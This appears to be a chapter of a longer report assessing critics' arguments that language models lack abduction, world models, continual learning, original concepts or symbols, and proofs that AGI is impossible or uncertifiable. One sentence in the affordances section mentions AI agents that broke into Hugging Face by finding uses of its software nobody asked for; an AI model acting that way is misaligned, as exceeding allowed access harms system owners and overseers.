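Sceptics have a poor record of forecasting benchmark scores, but a method can improve quickly and still have a ceiling. Several critics think pretraining, reinforcement learning and agents lack something specific that more computing power won't supply. The missing elements they name include abduction, a model of the physical world, learning after deployment, original concepts and explicit rules. Each claim implies that AI will keep failing at certain tasks, so by late 2026 there is some evidence for or against it.

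### Abduction

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap that led to general relativity, because Einstein can't have made it by induction or deduction. Induction would have had almost no error to learn from, since the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was less than one part in ten million of the angle the planet travels. A system trained to reduce prediction errors might just have added an unseen planet. Einstein can't have deduced the theory's starting points either, because they were premises, and a deduction can't supply its own premises.

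The remaining gap is abduction. Zahavy thinks Einstein's thought experiment about the lift required a mental simulation based on bodily experience, which language models don't have. But he thinks a present model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and Grossmann dropped nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's for weak gravity.

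The argument by elimination shows at most that the leap was neither induction nor deduction. To conclude that a language model can't make it, Zahavy also has to assume that language models can only do induction and deduction. He supports this by describing their training as statistical compression, but how a system learned doesn't determine how it reasons afterwards. Natural selection, for example, only keeps whatever reproduces, but it produced a mind like Einstein's. The text that models learn to predict is full of abductions, such as medical diagnoses and reports of software faults, so pretraining rewards finding likely explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards guesses that turn out to be right, however the model produced them.

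It is also doubtful that the thought experiment requires sensation. If a lift in empty space accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, its floor reaches an object released 2 metres above it in 0.64 seconds, whatever the object is made of. A ball dropped from that height on Earth takes the same time to land. A model can work this out from a textbook. The hard part was treating the match as a clue to what gravity is, and physicists failed to do that for two centuries even though they had bodily sensation.

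Zahavy accepts that ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, require an abductive leap, though not one that draws on physical experience. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, is therefore good evidence that a language model can perform some abduction.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether models stick to their default answer when it can't be right. In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two one-element sets, and the natural guess is that it has one element too. The researchers then limit the hidden set to at most three elements and require an operation on it that moves something, puts everything back when done twice, and leaves the element linked to the first set in place. The only solution is a set of three elements, where one stays put and the other two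 swap.

Three leading models gave a default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the right answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models, the default appeared only once in 13,300 constrained answers. But avoiding the default didn't guarantee success, as two older models that answer without reasoning first broke at least one rule in 99 per cent of their attempts. Shi and colleagues also supplied the constraints themselves, which is like telling a physicist in 1911 that gravity and acceleration must be indistinguishable and asking for the equations. Zahavy already grants that a model could derive the equations from that principle.

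*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a model that found a link between two areas of research without being told of it. The model looked at a diagram from research on the lasting traces of gravitational waves. It proposed that the central equations had the same structure as some that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer offers the case as evidence that such a leap is possible without a body, not as evidence that models make such leaps reliably.

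The evidence therefore goes against Zahavy's general claim. The narrower claim, that models won't supply the axioms of a new physical theory, has not been refuted. The candidate theory of quantum gravity that Chandrasekaran developed with GPT-6 Astra could count against it, but physicists would first have to accept the theory and establish which ideas came from the model.

### Planck and the cost of being wrong

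Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that language models can't make such leaps but doubt that they need a body to do so. They cite a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum field theory, without the lift thought experiment. Quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915, so Einstein couldn't have taken the same route.

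Balani and Panda's example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in packets of size *hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant. They say classical physics implied that a hot object gives off infinite energy at high frequencies, a result later called the "ultraviolet catastrophe". Planck could not ignore this. They conclude that a system will invent new axioms only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size. A language model uses as much energy to produce a wrong word as a right one, so its errors carry no such penalty.

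However, historians of physics Bomark and Renstrøm (2024), in *The Ultraviolet myth*, and Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, find that the ultraviolet catastrophe played no part in Planck's motivation. The accepted formula, Wien's law, worked well at high frequencies. In October 1900 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens told Planck that new measurements disagreed with it at low frequencies, and 12 days later Planck presented a formula that fit the data at both high and low frequencies.

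Planck's change to the formula was small. Let *x* be *hν*/*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is another constant. Wien's law makes the radiation proportional to *ν*³e^(−*x*), and Planck's makes it proportional to *ν*³/(e^*x* − 1). At *x* = 10 the two differ by less than 0.005 per cent, but at *x* = 0.1 Planck's figure is 10.5 times as large. Planck looked for a derivation only after he had the formula. He divided the energy into packets to count the ways of sharing it out, and according to Bomark and Renstrøm he regarded this as a mathematical trick. It was Einstein who argued, in 1905, that light itself consists of quanta.

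Planck began with data, fitted a curve and searched for premises that would yield it. Present systems can attempt each of those steps, so his work is an odd example of what they lack.

The argument about energy also covers only one word at a time. An agent whose program fails a test keeps working, and every failed attempt uses more computing power. Balani and Panda do cite another researcher's tests, in which the largest of three Llama models answered every familiar question correctly but only 17 per cent of the hardest ones, with about equal confidence in its words on both. This is a real weakness, because a system that can't detect when it is likely to be wrong will be slow to abandon a bad theory. But those models are old, and nobody has yet tested whether a physical penalty would improve a system's hypotheses.

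### World models

Yann LeCun also thinks that language models know too little about the physical world, but he bases his argument on amounts of data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he compared the text used to train a language model, about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. A person would need 170,000 years to read the text. At 20 megabytes a second, the child's optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much.

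Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because what a person sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also come to understand the physical world very well. LeCun's argument is stronger about the kind of data than about the amount, since text records so little about physical movement.

His proposed alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts a driving video pixel by pixel has to predict where every leaf on a tree will be, which is infeasible and wouldn't help a driver. In a JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and a planned action. Training compares this estimate with the encoder's output for the image that followed. Because training never compares the images themselves, the encoder can leave out details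 like the leaves while keeping information about the road.

Training can fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every image, because the predictor is then always right and the system learns nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, explains that developers prevent this "collapse" with an extra training objective that keeps information in the embeddings. *LeWorldModel* (2026), co-authored by LeCun, does so by pushing the embeddings toward a bell-shaped distribution.

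To plan, the system runs possible actions through the predictor and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the embedding of the goal. V-JEPA 2, one such system, learned from a huge collection of internet video and, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, "a small amount of interaction data" from robots. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the version for robots takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

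LeCun's predictions about language models have held up better on physical skills than on invention. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he described the models as systems with a gigantic memory that don't invent new solutions. The year's mathematical discoveries have refuted that. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or to clear the table and fill the dishwasher like a 10-year-old. AI still can't do either, although Waymo's record shows that a driving system can become very safe without learning so quickly.

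LeCun's own approach hasn't passed these tests either. *LeWorldModel* can plan only over short horizons and needs recordings that include the actions taken. LeCun left Meta to develop world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September 2026 he was still telling audiences that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

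Predicting abstract states may also help more with acting than with forming theories. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits received planets' positions rather than pixels, and it still didn't learn Newton's law.

### Learning after deployment

People usually get better at a job as they do it, but the numbers inside a language model stay fixed once its developers release it. Handling a company's first thousand invoices therefore does not by itself make the model better at handling the next one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers this a basic flaw. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals, acts, sees what happens and keeps learning from it.

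Developers can't just leave training switched on, because adjusting a network to new data tends to overwrite what it had learned before. Over time, the network can also become worse at learning. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in pictures. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Continually resetting a few little-used parts of the network prevented the decline, so the problem may be solvable. But those networks were tiny compared with a language model.

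Others reply that memory can do the same job. A model can reread its notes and earlier work, and many models can now take in very long texts at once. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without changes to its internal numbers, and did much better when the harness preserved its reasoning. This is learning from experience, although it lasts only as long as the text is kept.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Written instructions can't convey some skills, and an agent's memory is also limited. An agent that takes in 50,000 words a day fills a million-word memory in 20 working days, and then has to summarise its experience without knowing which details will matter. Developers can train later models on records of earlier models' work, but a company may need its assistant to learn a new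 procedure within days.

If the critics are right, agents should struggle most with jobs that last for months. So far they do, and some office agents lose track of constraints within a few hours. But Claude's six weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis show that a system with fixed weights can achieve a lot, at least when an expert guides it. A more direct test would be whether an agent does a job better in its sixth month than in its first without an upgrade to the underlying model.

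### Original concepts

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on AI safety, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind arrives at for itself from ideas it copies. Children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, then learn the word for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models don't learn this way. An idea can be original in this sense even if someone else had it first.

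Benson-Tilsen thinks a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that AI researchers have only a few of them. He therefore expects models to do badly at truly novel tasks and to need far more data than people do, and he does not think AGI within ten years is extremely likely.

Demski agreed that the models of the time had both weaknesses. When he asked them to prove new theorems, the proofs typically contained a basic logical error, and the errors in newer models' proofs were only harder to spot. But he expected progress to continue.

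Existing knowledge has many consequences that nobody has worked out. A model that could combine everything people know would surpass every human expert at answering questions, even without original concepts. Models can also infer things that their training data never states. A model trained only on a function's inputs and outputs, such as 3 giving 10 and 5 giving 16, can sometimes write the function's code, in this case 3*n* + 1.

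On the need for data, Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, which is encouraging, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and could barely stay on one subject for a page.

Another participant compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole, in which developers fix one shortcoming and another appears. Demski replied that developers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that they don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves, because models good enough at AI research could take over the work.

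Demski's complaint about proofs is out of date, and so is any version of Benson-Tilsen's argument that implies models will fail at every new problem. The claim about concepts is harder to judge. If critics can call every success a recombination of old ideas after the fact, no result can count against their claim. Astra invented its own notation for game mechanisms, which is modest evidence that a model can form concepts.

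Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that AI does well when a problem already fixes the kind of thing to look for, such as a set of points or a faster algorithm, but badly when someone has to decide that a new kind of object is worth studying. Turing made such a decision when he treated a clerk following a rulebook as something mathematics could describe. Évariste Galois made one when he explained why formulas using roots can solve some equations of the fifth degree but not others. His explanation led to group theory, which could not have come from a list of solved equations.

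In August, Gangloff described the headline results of AI systems such as AlphaEvolve as almost all examples and constructions. That description no longer fits the field as a whole, whose results now include the lower bound for matrix multiplication and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In these proofs, nobody has found a new kind of object comparable to a group, but mathematicians don't fully understand the Riemann proof yet.

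### Explicit rules

Gary Marcus argued long before language models that an intelligent system needs symbols as well as neural networks, meaning variables that can stand for anything and rules that apply to them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a network trained to copy binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it tends to answer 1110 when given 1111, because it never had to end an answer in 1. A person sees that the output equals the input and can apply that rule to any number.

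Critics expect networks to fail when a problem goes beyond their training, even if the rule stays the same. In 2025 researchers at Apple found an example in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Models that solved small versions failed at larger ones, such as ten discs, which take at least 1,023 moves. But a language model can write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

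A model that writes and runs such a program, or writes proofs in Lean, already combines a neural network with symbols. Marcus was right that symbols would be valuable, but less right about how models would get them. He has long called for hybrid designs, but developers have made a lot of progress by training ordinary language models to use existing programming languages.

Programs don't help if the model has set up the problem wrongly. In Zapier's Meridian Corp task, code can do the arithmetic of converting euros to dollars correctly but use the outdated rate. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they meant. Marcus also wants AI to keep an explicit model of its situation that records who is involved, what has happened and what has changed. Agents that miss an email halfway through a task need something like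 this. Saved notes are a crude version, and a harness could enforce a stricter one.

### Additions or a new foundation

Some of these critics would keep language models and add to them. Zahavy suggests connecting AI to interactive simulations, like those Google DeepMind's Genie generates, so that a system could cut the lift's cable and watch what happens. Farmer would surround a model with software that turns a problem into diagrams, searches other fields for the same pattern and tries to refute the match. Marcus would keep neural networks as one component of a hybrid system, although he doubts a language model should be at its centre.

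LeCun and Sutton want a different foundation, but both would keep parts of current methods. LeCun would still use neural networks that learn by prediction, but he would change what they predict. Sutton would keep reinforcement learning and drop the imitation of human text that now comes before it. Balani and Panda go further and suggest new hardware that uses more energy when its predictions are worse. Benson-Tilsen would require the most, because he thinks AI lacks many ideas that nobody has had yet.

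AI companies face a smaller obstacle if present methods need only additions than if they need new foundations. Demski pointed out that the companies had already changed their methods twice in a few years, first by training models on people's ratings of their answers and then by training them on problems with checkable solutions. A new foundation would probably take longer, unless present models helped to find it. It would also have to catch up with language models, which keep improving. So far, neither LeCun's nor Sutton's approach has produced a system that matches language models at forming theories.

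## Is there a proof that no computer could do it?

Most critics of present methods accept that some computer program could surpass humans, but disagree about what kind. A few philosophers, mathematicians and biologists think that no program could, but nobody has proved it. There is a fairly strong argument that a program with human abilities is possible, although the argument doesn't help us find one.

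### The argument from universal computation

The argument has three premises. Brains are physical objects. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory. And a simulated brain with the same inputs as a real one would produce the same kinds of outputs, such as the words of a proof or instructions to a builder. If all three are true, some program can form theories and direct actions as well as a person can.

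David Deutsch makes this argument in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He calls the second premise the universality of computation. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a passage from the full essay in which he says that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. John Searle had objected that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, after steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch replies that universality isn't a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

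The second premise therefore depends on those laws, and would be false if brains relied on undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate. The condition about time and memory also matters, because an exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this problem. Deutsch doubts that the brain's special abilities come from quantum computation, and says most researchers in his field agree. If they are right, a simulation could leave out most of the quantum detail.

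Such a program would only equal people. But as Gubrud argued in 1997, a machine that equals people will probably surpass them, since it doesn't tire and its owners can copy it.

The argument shows that a program exists, but not that anybody can find it. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists his views that AGI is inevitable but very hard and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The universality of computation is not evidence for or against that last claim. A large enough neural network with the right weights might be such a program, but pretraining and reinforcement learning might not find those weights.

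Deutsch finds it plausible that we need only one more idea to build an AGI. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasons that the information needed must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reader in the LessWrong discussion points out a gap in this reasoning. If the ability needs four components and chimpanzees already have three, the DNA differences contain only the fourth, but a programmer starting from nothing needs all four.

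### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that no computer could match a human mind starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which makes G true.

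The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that the mind is a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a program could prove everything that human mathematicians can. The program would amount to a formal system, so mathematicians could construct its statement G and see that G is true. The program couldn't prove G, so it couldn't do everything mathematicians can after all.

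Lucas and Penrose must assume that the mathematicians know the program is consistent. Gödel showed only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can usually prove that much itself. People can be fairly confident that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a program that reproduced all of human mathematical ability would probably be enormous, and nobody could tell by reading it that it would never lead to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong even about short lists. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

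Mathematicians also make mistakes and correct them, and a program can do the same. It might guess that F is consistent because long use has produced no contradiction, and accept G for that reason, much as people do. Gödel's theorem allows this, because it limits only what a consistent system can prove, and the program would reasonably believe G without having proved it.

People have similar blind spots. Lucas, for example, can't assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, yet everybody else can see that it's true. This doesn't make him less intelligent than they are. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that present neural networks can't become AGI at any scale, but even it includes an appendix against the Gödelian argument.

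A program could surpass people at forming theories even if Lucas and Penrose were right that every program misses some mathematical truth that people can see. The truth that Gödel's method produces is a very long statement about the program's own proofs, and a system could miss it while forming better theories of physics than any physicist.

Penrose also makes the stronger claim that understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. If true, this would make the second premise of the argument from universal computation false, but Gödel's theorem provides no evidence about what happens in brains. Penrose accepts that people might one day build a device that uses the same processes. Such a device wouldn't be a computer in the usual sense, but it could still be an AGI.

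### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the mind is a computation, so they don't dispute that a suitable program exists. But they argue that nobody could find it by learning from data, because the time and data needed would grow astronomically as situations became more complex.

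They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of *n* bits. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a behaviour people might show in a given situation. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows, such as 1/*n*². If half of the possible behaviours are suitable and *n* is 100, being right 50.01 per cent of the time is enough. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

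To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain length predicts every label, or no such program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. This can be hard because the labels might come from a cipher with a secret key. A short program containing the key would predict all of them, but they would look random to anyone without it. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, so on the standard assumption about such problems, no efficient method solves every case.

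Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the best resulting program on new strings. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an efficient way to build and join the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole.

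The proof's weak point is its assumption about the data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires Ingenia's method to work on any data that an efficient process could generate, including the output of ciphers. No method can do that, as computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more regular; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human data even if it fails on ciphers.

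Guerzhoy shows that the proof doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. A neural network did that in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

Computer scientists often distinguish a problem's hardest cases from the ones that actually occur. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any setting of its weights will classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, so even this tiny network is intractable to train in the worst case. Developers still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need a method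 that works on every possible set of examples.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human data does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data includes what they write down, the learner sees the intermediate steps, and the problem may become much easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the key to a cipher, learning is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

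Present models are some evidence that human behavior can be learned to a useful degree, since they predict unseen text and code far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their result is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success on simple ones proves little. But the theorem doesn't give the level of complexity at which learning fails, so it can't show that everyday human situations are past that level.

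The proof also concerns a different goal from the one in the definition of AGI. Ingenia has to match what people do, but a system can surpass people without resembling them. Stockfish, for example, would be a poor predictor of a beginner's chess moves because its own are so much better. And if minds are computations, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, people can't learn arbitrary ciphers from examples either, so this limit doesn't prevent machines from surpassing them.

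### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In a 2022 paper on how organisms come to know the world, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a different argument, which starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The list has no natural end or order, and knowing that a screwdriver opens paint tins doesn't let anyone deduce that it can spear fish. Roli and colleagues conclude that nobody can define all the possible uses beforehand, that algorithms therefore can't handle them, and that only organisms can discover truly new ones.

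This argument rests on two premises, not on a theorem like Gödel's. The main premise, that nobody can write a complete list of uses, is plausible. The other, that an algorithm can find a use only if somebody has listed it, is much more doubtful. A chess program finds good positions without a list of them, by generating positions and evaluating them. In principle, a program could generate every possible sentence about a screwdriver, which would eventually include every use that anyone could describe. The hard part would be picking out the few uses worth trying and testing them. People face the same problem of efficient search, since they can't list every use either.

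AI systems have also found uses that their makers didn't plan. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture applied number theory to a problem about points in a plane. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found ways to use its software that nobody had asked them to look for.

Roli and colleagues could reply that these discoveries took place in software or mathematics, where people had already fixed the basic elements, and that the systems' goals came from their training or instructions. An organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, and on their view this is why new opportunities matter to it. That may be a real difference between organisms and present AI. But the definition of AGI doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, and it isn't clear why a goal from someone else would stop a system from noticing that a screwdriver could spear a fish.

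The argument also conflicts with the universality of computation. If a computer could simulate a person and a workshop accurately enough, the simulated person would find new uses for the simulated screwdriver. Roli and colleagues therefore have to deny that any program could simulate a living thing that accurately. They would need evidence that organisms do something computers can't simulate, and the open-ended list of uses isn't such evidence.

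If they were right, the consequences for AGI would be more serious than those of the Gödelian argument. A system that missed one strange truth about its own proofs could still run a laboratory, but one that could never find a new use for anything would fail whenever it had to improvise. It could hardly surpass people at manipulating reality across domains.

### Why no procedure can certify every AGI

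*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is an AGI. The argument is about recognising an AGI, so it doesn't prove that building one is impossible.

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way to score performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system qualifies if it meets nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and accurately estimating its chance of success. Whether it meets them depends only on its behavior, not on how its code is written.

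Henry Rice published a theorem in the 1950s that covers properties of this kind. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

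Suppose we had a perfect AGI certifier, and let A be a program that really is an AGI. To find out whether some other program P ever finishes, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If P finishes, the new program is an AGI, though it may take a long time to start. If P runs forever, the new program never does anything, so it isn't an AGI. We could therefore find out whether P finishes by running the certifier on the new program. But no procedure can determine whether P finishes for every P, so a perfect certifier can't exist.

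The proof needs A, so it assumes that at least one AGI is possible. It can't also be evidence that none is.

Applying Rice's theorem here is problematic because it covers programs with unlimited time, while Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If an agent has an hour for each task, a certifier can run the new program for an hour and fail it if P is still running. With a finite set of tasks, the certifier could in principle try all of them, so the question would be decidable. Trying them all would often be hopeless in practice, since there are about 10⁹⁰ different 300-bit tasks, but this is a limit of time and computing power rather than the logical barrier that Rice's theorem describes.

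Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt, but a program that prints one word and stops clearly will. Researchers might likewise establish a lot about one particular system. They can also use statistics. If a system succeeds on all of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks of some kind, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3 per cent of such tasks. This is weaker than a proof, but we don't require a proof of competence from surgeons or engineers either.

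Majumdar also concludes that plans for AI to improve itself are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI certifying its successors as AGIs. That may be true of plans that require a guarantee. But a company or an AI system can test a new model against the old one and keep whichever does better, without deciding whether either is an AGI.

Majumdar also proves that a change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. The paper describes the change as arbitrarily small, but the proof doesn't support this for every system. If an AGI is allowed to fail on 5 per cent of tasks and a system currently fails on none, it keeps its status until tasks it can't do make up more than 5 per cent of the total. Only a system already close to the limit could lose its status through a tiny change.

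A system could surpass humans without being the best possible agent or being shown to be general. Nobody has shown that humans are general, and they fall far short of AIXI, the ideal agent, which is impossible to compute.
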